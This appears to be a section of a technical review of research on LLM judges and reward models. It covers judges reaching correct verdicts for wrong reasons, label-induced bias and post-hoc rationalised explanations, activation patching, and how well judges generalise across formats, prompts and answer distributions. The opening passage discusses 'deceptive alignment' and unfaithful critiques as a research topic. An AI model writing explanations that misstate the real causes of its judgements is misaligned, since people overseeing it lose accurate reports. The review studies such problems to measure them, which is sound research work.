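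Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well during training to hide different aims. Here, o3-mini seems to have judged by appearances and accurately reported doing so, and nothing in these measurements suggests that it hides anything.

### Why lucky verdicts are common

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF), Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several models mathematics problems from MATH-500 and pairs of responses to judge from HelpSteer3, then checked the reasoning behind the correct results. In mathematics, very few correct answers came from invalid solutions. On HelpSteer3, the share of correct verdicts with a flawed critique was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

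The main explanation is the number of possible results. If the answer to a mathematics problem could be any number, a model with faulty reasoning is very unlikely to reach the right one. A judge that chooses between two answers can be right about half the time by guessing. Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are also easy to guess, so developers who train models on mathematics often remove them or rewrite them so that the model must supply the answer. This isn't possible for a pairwise judge, because its task is to choose between two answers.

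The earlier calculation about a teacher that sometimes guesses also applies to judges. If a judge either finds the deciding reason or guesses, and its accuracy is a, wrong guesses make up 1 − a of all pairs, and so do lucky ones. The share of correct verdicts that are lucky is then

lucky share = (1 − a) / a

Applying the formula to the HelpSteer3 results in R-Align gives the following comparison:

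| Judge | Lucky share if it only guessed | Measured spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 35% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 34% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 5.6% |

Blind guessing could account for most of Qwen3-14B's spurious verdicts, but not for RRM-32B's. RRM-32B must often reach the right verdict on grounds that work better than chance but differ from the reference critique. Those grounds could be surface features that tend to go with better answers, or valid reasons that the reference doesn't mention. Gemini 3 Pro falls far below the guessing rate, so most of its wrong verdicts are probably not guesses and may rest on definite grounds for disagreeing with the experts.

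The contrast with mathematics is probably somewhat exaggerated, because some of the HelpSteer3 critiques judged flawed may simply reflect a different view. The researchers compared each critique with what particular people wrote, and people can prefer the same answer for different reasons. For MATH-500, they compared each solution with a reference solution, and whether a step follows is largely a matter of fact.

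### How much depends on the measure

R-Align and RM-NLHF both test Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3. R-Align reports a 12.4% rate of correct verdicts with bad critiques, while RM-NLHF reports 26.1%. The test conditions weren't identical, since the model's accuracy also differs (78.4% in R-Align and 82.1% in RM-NLHF). The two papers also judge critiques by different standards.

Lai and colleagues require a critique to name the deciding difference. In RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues measure how much the judge's main arguments overlap with those in the human critique. Their training reward uses an F1 score, which combines the share of the human arguments that the judge found with the share of the judge's arguments that are also in the human critique. A critique passes if it scores above 0.5. Arguments that the judge adds to those in the human critique lower its score, even if they are true.

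The earlier Moon landing question shows the difference. Suppose people preferred "1969" to the friendly passage because the passage has the wrong year and is much too long. A judge also prefers "1969" and gives four reasons: the passage has the wrong year, is too chatty, doesn't name the mission and cites no source.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R-Align | The critique names the wrong year, which decided the preference | Passes |
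| Rationale Consistency | 1 of 2 human points found | 0.50 |
| RM-NLHF's training rule | 1 of 2 human arguments found, 1 of 4 judge's arguments shared, so F1 = 0.33 | Fails |

All four reasons are true in this example, but the critique still fails one of the tests. Neither 12.4% nor 26.1% is the correct rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rates from different papers are not comparable.

#### One model in three roles

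Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest spurious correctness on each of R-Align's three benchmarks, but it also wrote the reference critiques and acted as the meta-judge, so it was comparing its own critiques with its own references. Its result on PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human preferences, is especially suspicious. Its accuracy there is only 62.7%, below RRM-32B's 65.1%, yet its spurious correctness is 1.6%, compared with 62.4% for RRM-32B. A very careful judge could produce this pattern on noisy labels, but so could a judge whose critiques match the references because it wrote both.

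The problem is less serious on HelpSteer3, where Gemini 3 Pro had to combine the experts' comments into one critique and treat their findings as correct. On PPE-Preference and RewardBench 2, it received only the label and was told to explain why the preferred answer was better. If it found no important difference, it had to justify the label with minor ones such as tone or formatting. A reference written this way can itself be a rationalisation, particularly if the label is wrong.

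Lai and colleagues had people repeat the meta-judge's task for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions agreed well with theirs (F1 = 0.90). A meta-judge that approved every critique would score 0.75 if 60% of them deserved to pass. But the annotators only decided whether each critique matched the reference, so the check supports Gemini 3 Pro as a meta-judge without showing whether its references were right.

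The gap between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B is much harder to attribute to self-agreement than Gemini 3 Pro's first place, because neither Qwen3-14B nor RRM-32B wrote the references. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also have low rates, which suggests that the references are not peculiar to Gemini models.

A test in RM-NLHF shows why researchers use human critiques as references when assessing other critiques. The team labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's assessments matched 36 of the labels when it saw no human critique, and 45 when it compared the main arguments with those in the human critique. For GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, the matches rose from 13 to 36. The sample is small, but both differences are large.

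#### Valid reasons that are not on the list

In the Thatcher example, Rationale Consistency gives no credit for a good reason. Thatcher's cabinet had no Geoffrey Hurd, but it did include Douglas Hurd, and the user had probably confused his first name with Geoffrey Howe's. One of the experts noticed this, but GPT-5 left the remark out when it prepared the list, on the grounds that it was not a criticism of either answer. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair, its critique included the objection that the losing answer had switched to Howe when the user probably meant Douglas Hurd. This objection matched nothing on the list. GPT-5 still scored 100% because its other reasons covered all three points on the list, but a judge that gave only this objection would have scored zero.

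Such gaps are likely because Wang and colleagues keep only faults in their lists, so a judge that prefers an answer for its strengths may find no matching point on them. The experts' reading of the question can also be debatable. In the Tips example, the user didn't say whether the limit of 100 meant characters or words, and if it meant words, the experts' complaint about length no longer applies.

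Lai and colleagues accept that a pair can have several valid reasons but consider this mostly a theoretical problem. They cite the low rates of strong models, which tend to give the same reasons as the references. This is good evidence that many pairs have one obvious deciding difference, but weaker evidence about the pairs on which a judge and the reference disagree, where a second valid reason is most likely. A long critique is also more likely to include the deciding difference, though Rationale Consistency limits this advantage by allowing at most five reasons.

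### From matching reasons to causes

Even if a critique matches the experts' reasons perfectly, those reasons may not have produced the verdict. A judge might choose an answer because it came first in the prompt, then identify the wrong year in the other answer only when justifying its choice. Its critique would still pass all of the tests above. A judge might also reject an answer because of the wrong year, then write about clarity.

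A critique that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token can depend only on the text before it. A critique that comes first can influence the verdict, but it doesn't have to, because the judge can still base its verdict directly on the two answers.

Experiments can go further by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. Researchers have changed the explanations a model learns from, the labels a judge sees next to the answers, and the judge's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt).

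### Training on shuffled explanations

Training a model on explanations might help only because the extra text, whatever its content, makes the examples harder to memorise. In that case, irrelevant explanations should help as well. In an early experiment, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) tested this by shuffling human-written explanations so that each was paired with an example it wasn't written for.

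The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a sentence saying that a family is playing in the tide contradicts one saying that they are sitting down to dinner. The researchers trained a small language model, BART-large, on 1,000 examples without explanations, with the original explanations and with the shuffled ones. The table shows accuracy without explanations and the change in percentage points from adding them, averaged over five runs.

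| Test | No explanations | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Questions edited so that the answer changes | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Questions on which common word cues mislead | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| HANS, which tests reliance on sentence structure | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |

The original explanations helped and the shuffled ones hurt, except on HANS, where all three versions scored close to 50% and the differences were within the margin of error. Three other small models showed a similar trend. Both sets contained the same sentences, so the content of the explanations matters. This is close to the control described earlier for judges, in which critiques keep their form but lose their reasoning.

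However, shuffling both removes the reasoning and attaches false statements to the examples, which may explain why shuffled explanations were worse than none. Genuine explanations did not always help. With more training data, they often made models rely more on misleading cues. On a separate set of commonsense questions, explaining why the right option is right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while explaining why the others are wrong lowered it by 4.1.

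The experiment can't show what drives a verdict. The models gave their answer first and the explanation afterwards, so the explanation could influence the answer only through training. The models also had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than current judges.

### Changing the labels on the answers

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether irrelevant labels influence both the verdict and its explanation. Their judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each comparing two summaries of a document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little reason to prefer either. The researchers then varied the labels:

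- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **True:** one label marks a summary as the work of a language model, and the other marks a summary as the work of an older, traditional method.
- **Flipped:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** a summary carries a credible badge that says nothing about quality.
- **Reveal after:** the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the true ones.

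If a judge relies only on the texts, neither its verdict nor its explanation should change between conditions. Tapwal and colleagues measured what share of the change from the blind condition went in the direction the label favours. With true labels, this share was 1.00 for all five judges, and with placebo badges it was about 1.00 for three of them. With flipped labels, it was close to zero.

A value of 1.00 can reflect a very small change. If a judge picks each summary half the time without labels and the favoured one 52% of the time with them, the value is 1.00 because all of the change is towards the label. The flipped result is also puzzling. When two summaries are equivalent, the "true" labels are no truer than the flipped ones, so a judge that relies on the words "language model" should follow them in both conditions. The asymmetry suggests that something besides the meaning of the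 labels, such as a remaining position preference, affected the result.

The reveal condition gives a clearer sign of influence. After seeing the corrected labels, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. Some of these changes may be a reaction to being corrected, since the new information could imply that the first verdict was wrong.

The explanations changed even when the verdict didn't. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations for unchanged verdicts used language that fitted the label, compared with 25–35% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% or less for the other three judges. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations differed from the blind ones by 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the two texts would have nearly opposite meanings, which is unlikely for two comments on the same summaries, so this measure is harder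 to trust than the share of explanations that fitted the label.

In the standard prompt, the judge had to give its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation justified a decision it had already made. Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first did not solve this problem. In another test, padding one summary with redundant text moved 4–11% of verdicts towards the longer summary with the standard prompt, and 9–14% with the list of criteria. The criteria may have given the judges more ways to justify preferring a longer summary, such as calling it more complete.

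A stricter procedure worked better. The judges first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, and then gave a verdict. Padding now changed at most 2% of verdicts, and revealing the true labels changed only 5–22%. This supports the idea that evidence written before the verdict can constrain it. But the judges declared a tie for 82–94% of equivalent summaries, compared with almost none under the standard prompt. Ties leave fewer preferences for a label to change, so the option to call one could explain some of the improvement.

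Label tests can show that a critique has left out a cause, when a label changes the verdict and the critique never mentions it. They can't show that a critique is complete, because a judge that ignores every label might still write reasons that have nothing to do with its choice. Tapwal and colleagues therefore describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient. Their results cover only summaries and come without confidence intervals.

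### Editing the judge's activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for causes of the verdict inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, each passing its activations to the next. In activation patching, researchers run a judge on two versions of an input, copy the activations at one layer from one run into the other, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the activations at that layer contain information that can determine the verdict.

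They did this with 41 open judges. In the median judge, patching first reliably reversed the verdict 58% of the way through the layers. They also translated the activations at each layer into a verdict, as if the model had stopped there. These verdicts matched the final one only from 91% of the way through. In a model with 40 layers, patching could reverse the verdict at about layer 23, but the verdict would become readable only at about layer 36. The depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten points in each model, on a small sample of pairs.

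In the experiment, the visible verdict appeared late in a computation that other information had already shaped. The layers are stages in computing a single token, and the researchers took the verdict from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible verdicts. They did not test a judge that first writes several paragraphs, so the experiment doesn't show that judges reach a verdict before writing a critique.

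The position of the answers can also affect the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced part of this position bias to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. Switching off these heads reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. A critique that discusses only accuracy and style would omit the effect of position.

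Judges can also contain useful information that doesn't reach the verdict. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the more attractive answer is the worse one, 50 judges were right in only 45.6% of cases, averaged over both answer orders. A small classifier trained on their activations picked the better answer in 84.6% of cases. Much of this accuracy came from surface features such as length, but after the researchers removed the influence of nine of these features, the classifier was still right in 68.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. A critique that misses the deciding reason therefore doesn't prove that the judge failed to detect it.

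Mukherjee and Sitaram use classifiers to show that information can be read from a judge's activations, and patching experiments to show that changing the activations can change the verdict. They distinguish both findings from a third claim, which they leave open, that the judge used that particular information to decide. This third claim would have to be true for the critique to give the real reason for the verdict.

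The closest evidence that critique text can influence a judgement comes from Ankner and colleagues' hybrid reward models. These models lost accuracy when the scoring layer had been trained on another model's critiques, which would be hard to explain if the critiques did not affect its scores. For a judge that writes its verdict as text, a researcher could test this by stopping it just before the verdict, changing "gives the wrong year" to "gives the right year" in its critique, and letting it finish. If such edits never changed the verdict, the judge would not be relying on its critique.

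## Do trained judges cope with a new evaluation format?

Trained judges often cope poorly with a new evaluation format. Judges trained to output only a verdict in one format have lost much of their accuracy in another, and one became much less accurate than the model it was trained from. In the same experiment, a judge trained with reinforcement learning to reason before its verdict coped much better, but the two judges differed in what they wrote as well as in how they were trained. Even rewording the instruction changes some verdicts, both from trained judges and from general-purpose models not trained as judges.

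### Early judges outside their own format

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test, which ran four open judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one answer, and Auto-J to do both. The last column of the table gives the correlation with reference scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

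| Judge | Trained to | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Compare | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | Compare | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | Compare and score | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B, choosing | Score | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer | Score | 54.2% | 45.3% | – |
| GPT-4 | Neither | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

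Prometheus beat GPT-4 at scoring single answers but did very badly when it had to choose between two. GPT-4 did well in both formats, but it had an advantage on the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests because it also wrote their reference labels. People labelled PandaLM's pairs.

Most rows in the table change both the format and the questions, but the two Prometheus rows differ only in format. On the same pairs, accuracy was 24.6% when the prompt asked the judge to choose an answer, and 54.2% when the judge scored each answer in its usual way and a program compared the scores. Much of the failure therefore came from the format. A judge that kept producing scores when asked for a choice would fail in this way even if it had assessed the answers well.

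All four judges were trained on single questions and answers. On MT-Bench, where conversations have several turns, their accuracy was between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

The judges also followed new instructions poorly. Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, but both kept to their old output format. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on PandaLM's pairs from 64.4% to 70.0%. Telling Auto-J and Prometheus to look only for factual errors or toxic language, instead of judging overall quality, changed their accuracy by about four points at most, usually downwards. The exception was a safety test, where one such instruction raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

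Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had reduced the judges to classifiers for a single task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of the size that outputs only a label, on the same data. It reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's pairs, only a point below JudgeLM, so a large language model's wider abilities added almost nothing within the training format. This explains why the judges had few other abilities to use when the format changed, but it doesn't show that they relied on surface features, since a classifier can also learn real differences in quality.

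### From one image to two

These judges date from 2023, and newer starting models have not removed the problem. In the Meta study *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained image judges from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each training example came from one of six datasets and had one image and a binary label. The judge had to decide whether the image was safe, matched a text, or met a standard such as looking natural.

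One judge learned the labels by supervised fine-tuning. The other, MT-RL-Judge, learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the correct label and the required layout. They did about equally well in the training format. Average macro-F1, which gives each possible verdict equal weight, was 79.9% for the fine-tuned judge and 79.7% for MT-RL-Judge, compared with 67.3% for the untrained model.

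The researchers then used MJ-Bench, in which a judge chooses between two images. It covers safety and text matching, both of which were in the training data.

| Judge | Safety, one image | Safety, two images | Text matching, two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.78 | 73.07 | 59.41 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.49 | 49.40 | 55.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.22 | 82.23 | 60.59 |

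The supervised judge was the best of the three at judging the safety of a single image. With two images, it scored 24 points below the untrained model and about as well as a random guess. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because the untrained model scored about 73% in both formats. MT-RL-Judge kept most of what it had learned about safety. On text matching, it scored only 1.2 points above the untrained model, which could easily be chance. The evidence that its training carried over therefore comes mostly from the safety task.

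The comparison does not isolate the training method. The supervised judge's training prompts required a single word and forbade any explanation. MT-RL-Judge's prompts required it to reason first and then give a label. Separating the two differences would take four judges, and Wu and colleagues trained only two of them on all six collections:

| Training method | Label only | Reasoning, then label |
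|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.40 on safety | Not trained |
| Reinforcement learning | Not trained | 82.23 on safety |

The paper doesn't include a supervised judge trained to reproduce written reasoning, which would show what synthetic critiques do. Without that comparison, the 33-point gap could come from reinforcement learning, the reasoning, or both. The paper also doesn't print its MJ-Bench prompts, so it is unclear whether the supervised judge it did include could reason before choosing, and how many of that judge's errors were unusable outputs.

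### From two answers to one, with critiques

In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained a supervised judge that does write critiques. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer is correct or contains invented information. Every training example had a critique followed by a verdict. The critiques came from the model itself when it could reach the right verdict, and otherwise from DeepSeek-R1.

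To build pairs from the labelled single answers, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 write a counterpart to each one with the opposite label, changing as little else as possible. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two answers in both orders, and the researchers kept a pair only if both verdicts matched the intended labels. They tested the judges only in the pointwise format.

| Training data | Macro-F1 on single answers |
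|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Average of the two trained models | 86.6 |
| Both kinds of data together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs of answers raised the pointwise score by only 1.4 points, while training on single answers, with the same questions and criteria, raised it by 13.4. Very little of the pairwise judge's training carried over to pointwise scoring, despite the written critiques, though the judge did not collapse as the image judge had.

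Some of this loss may come from a difference between the tasks rather than from overfitting to a format. Comparing two answers requires only determining which is better, while scoring one also requires a threshold. A judge can rank an answer with one invented detail above an answer with three without having learned whether one is enough to fail. Training on pairs teaches comparison more directly than it teaches the threshold.

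Adding pairs to the single answers in the judge's training data did help, raising scores by 2.5 points on average. The largest gain was on invented information, from 94.9% to 99.6%. The combined training set was larger and contained new answers, so the extra data may account for some of the improvement.

Earlier work on the judge Prometheus 2 found that training a separate model for each format and averaging their parameters worked better than training one model on both. Zangooei and colleagues found that joint training worked better, and they attribute this to differences in how much each format depends on each parameter. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 0 for single answers and 1 for pairs, and the loss rises nine times as steeply for single answers. Averaging the two models equally sets the parameter to 0.5. Joint training with equal weights minimises 9x² + (x − 1)², which gives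 x = 0.1, close to the best value for single answers. Consistent with this explanation, the averaged models' scores fell from 86.6% when the pairwise model's share was a quarter to 81.3% when it was three quarters. Averaging can still work better when the two models learn from unrelated data, because their independent errors partly cancel out.

### Is reinforcement learning enough?

In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) directly compare training methods for judges that all write critiques. They trained versions of CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. Two versions learned from critiques by Llama-3.1-70B, one through supervised fine-tuning and the other through DPO. Another learned by GRPO, with rewards for the verdict and the layout. The table gives consistent accuracy on two benchmarks of hard reasoning problems.

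| Version | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting judge | 49.1% | 37.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on critiques | 42.9% | 33.0% |
| DPO on critiques | 46.6% | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 52.0% | 41.3% |

Imitating critiques made the judge worse on both benchmarks, while reinforcement learning made it better. This supports the view that the training method itself matters. However, all the tests were pairwise, like the training. The teacher may also have been a poor judge of hard problems, in which case imitation would have copied its mistakes.

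Xu and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, because judges trained this way still sometimes change their verdicts when the answers swap places. After ordinary GRPO, the verdicts in both orders agreed for 73.4% of JudgeBench pairs, up from 68.9%. Adding a swapped copy of every pair to the training data raised agreement to 77.7% but doubled the training time.

Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as separate problems, so a judge that always picks the first answer learns nothing. Its verdicts are all right when the better answer comes first and all wrong when it comes second, which makes the rewards within each group identical. Xu and colleagues add a second advantage, calculated over both orders together. Half the verdicts in the combined group are right, so they get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. This discourages the judge from picking the first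 answer when it is worse. The change raised agreement between the orders to 81.1% and consistent accuracy to 56.9%, with no extra training time.

Another comparison shows that the benefits of training can be uneven. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports how unstable judges are when answers are swapped, with lower scores being better. An untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.530. JudgeLRM-3B, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 0.515, and was steadier than the untrained model on mathematics and safety but less so on factual questions. M-Prometheus-3B, trained to imitate synthetic critiques, scored 0.245. The two trained judges used different training data, so this comparison doesn't rank the methods, but it shows that imitation can produce the steadier judge.

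*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also claims that judges trained only by reinforcement learning do worse than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. The evidence is weak, because the paper compares published models that differ in much more than their training method. JudgeLRM-7B scored 76.3% on RewardBench, against 89.2% for CompassJudger2-7B and 88.4% for ArmoRM-8B. But CompassJudger2 was also trained with reinforcement learning, and ArmoRM is a scalar reward model. On JudgeBench, JudgeLRM and ArmoRM both scored 55.8%. A more telling result is that JudgeLRM-7B did worse than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three of the four benchmarks.

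### Rewording the instructions

Changing a judge's prompt can alter the judge's score, though researchers often don't regard a new prompt as a new format. When Xu and colleagues replaced CompassJudger's prompt with their own, accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 3.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and fell by 4.0 and 4.6 points for the two larger versions. These shifts are as large as many of the gains that papers report for new training methods.

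Some of the change in verdicts after a rewording is random, because a judge may also give two different verdicts on an identical prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separate the two effects. They gave 25 models 880 items under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." They also repeated each instruction unchanged. Their measure is

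effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

A negative result means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. The table gives the average effect in percentage points.

| Task | Output | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | −5.7 |
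| Choose the better answer | A or B | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 |

Models from one developer tend to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the results by developer. With this grouping, only the first two effects were clearly larger than two points, the smallest effect they consider meaningful in practice. More than half of the coherence effect came from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for inconsistent ratings than a two-point scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the effect shrank from −18.1 to −7.4.

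The subtraction can also make a noisy judge look steady. On coherence, Llama 3 8B always gave the same rating for an identical prompt but agreed with itself only 66.8% of the time across wordings, an effect of −33.2. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself 67.0% of the time on identical prompts and 61.6% across wordings, an effect of −5.4. DeepSeek was no steadier across wordings than Llama, but its effect was smaller because its ratings already varied when the prompt stayed the same. The researchers therefore exclude results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

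The method works only if the two instructions in each pair mean the same thing. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which one template reversed the meaning of yes and no, making every judge look less stable than it was. Automated checks now catch such errors, but nobody has independently confirmed that all forty pairs are equivalent. The models tested were general-purpose, so the results are a baseline for trained judges. A trained judge has overfitted to its prompt only if rewording the prompt affects the judge more than it affects the model the judge was trained from.

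### A sound judgement with the wrong output

A judge may score poorly in a new format either because it assesses the answers badly or because it converts a good assessment into the wrong output. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of five open general-purpose models to distinguish these causes. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

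The researchers gave each model the same items in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as yes or no. They traced which connections between the model's components affected the result. The two formats shared components in the middle and later layers, followed by components that served only one format. For Gemma-3-12B on a grammar task, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed served both formats, nine only ratings and five only labels.

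Feldhus and colleagues also used activation patching to check whether these connections were enough to produce the ratings. In 21 of 25 model-task combinations, restoring the original activations along at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between an item and an altered version of it. They conclude that tests across formats partly measure the output stage and can understate how well a model evaluates.

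This could explain part of the supervised image judge's collapse. The judge may still have detected the unsafe image but been unable to turn that into a choice. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared two ways of reporting on a single item and used no specially trained judges. Fine-tuning on bare labels could also damage the shared components, not just the output stage. Researchers could test this by training a small classifier to identify the unsafe image from the judge's activations.

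### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows whether a judge trained on synthetic critiques has learned their content or their template. Finding out would require training judges on critiques that make the same points in different forms, which no published study appears to have done.

*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write critiques under randomly rewritten instructions, which varied the judge's role, the criteria and the output style. The resulting 32-billion-parameter judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The study didn't train a comparison judge on a single template, so it is unknown what effect the varied instructions had.

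Qian and colleagues compared critiques with different structures. They had several models judge each pair, discuss their disagreements and settle on a verdict, then trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to write out the whole discussion. This judge scored 83.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 77.6% for a version trained on ordinary critiques and 76.3% for one trained only on labels. The discussions were longer than ordinary critiques and contained more arguments, so the gain could come from their content, length or structure.

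The experiment could run as follows:

1. Reduce each teacher critique to a list of points, such as "B gives the wrong year" and "B is friendlier", plus the verdict.
2. Write out every list in ten templates that differ in their headings, the order of the points and their length, and check that each version makes the same points.
3. Train one judge on a single template and another on a mixture of eight, with the same pairs and the same number of examples. Train a third on the verdicts alone.
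4. Test all three, and the untrained model, on new pairs with prompts that ask for the familiar templates and for the two that no judge has seen.

The untrained model's results show whether the new templates are harder. Suppose the single-template judge falls from 80% to 65% on the new templates and the untrained model falls from 70% to 68%. Two points of the judge's 15-point loss would then reflect difficulty, and the other 13 its training. If the mixed-template judge lost only two or three points, variety in the critiques would have prevented most of the loss due to training.

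Length is the hardest feature to vary fairly. Longer critiques usually contain more points, so the long versions would have to restate points without adding any. Putting the verdict before the critique needs a separate test, because the critique could then no longer influence the verdict. Researchers should also count unusable outputs separately from wrong verdicts, and repeat identical prompts to measure random variation. Repeating the experiment with reinforcement learning, with and without written reasoning, would help explain why MT-RL-Judge coped with a new format when the supervised image judge did not.

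## Do trained judges cope with new questions, newer answers and new tasks?

Even a judge whose output format never changes has to assess new questions and newer answers, because users ask new things and developers keep releasing better models. In the most controlled study of these shifts, judges trained on teacher critiques lost about five points on new maths questions but kept most of what they had learned in training. Tasks with different standards of quality were much harder. For example, reward models trained on general preferences did no better than chance at choosing between research ideas.

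### Separating questions from answers

Singh and colleagues treat a judge's input as a question and an answer, each drawn from its own distribution. They took questions with checkable answers from DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Nine open models answered each question 20 times, and their success rates fell into two distinct groups. On DeepScaleR, weak models such as Gemma-2-9B were right 17–26% of the time, while strong ones such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B were right 42–50% of the time.

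Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising the better model's style. GPT-4o wrote critiques of the pairs. The researchers used these critiques to train Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B by supervised fine-tuning, by DPO, or by both at once. For each combination of model and training method, they trained one judge on the weak models' answers and another on the strong models' answers.

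The raw scores below are for the 24-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO and tested on DeepScaleR questions it had not seen. They are consistent accuracies, so a judge that guessed would score 25%.

| Judge | Weak models' answers | Strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.75 | 38.03 |
| Trained on weak models' answers | 68.56 | 65.36 |
| Trained on strong models' answers | 66.30 | 69.73 |

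Singh and colleagues build their measures from differences between such scores. The last row below also uses the weak-trained judge's score of 76.57 on fresh answers to questions from its training data.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | The weak-trained judge on strong and on weak answers | 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20 |
| Retraining benefit | The strong-trained and weak-trained judges on strong answers | 69.73 − 65.36 = +4.37 |
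| Backward compatibility | The strong-trained and weak-trained judges on weak answers | 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26 |
| Question generalisation | The weak-trained judge on unseen and on seen questions | 68.56 − 76.57 = −8.01 |

The paper's text gives this judge's retraining benefit as 7.6 points. In the raw scores, that figure belongs to Ministral-8B trained with both methods.

### Newer answers

Future-proofing was negative for every model and training method, and Singh and colleagues conclude that judges do not generalise to stronger models' answers. But much of the drop is probably because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, even for untrained models. On DeepScaleR, the nine judges trained on weak models' answers scored an average of 3.6 points lower on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers, and the three untrained models scored 3.5 points lower. The comparison is rough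 because the untrained models were already fairly close to guessing and had less room to fall.

The retraining benefit is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same answers. Retraining helped in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points on DeepScaleR and 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro, and it helped least with supervised fine-tuning alone. The judges had therefore learned something specific to the answers in their training data. The reverse shift also shows this, because eight of the nine judges trained on strong models' answers did worse on weak models' answers than on strong ones, even though untrained models judge the weak models' answers more accurately.

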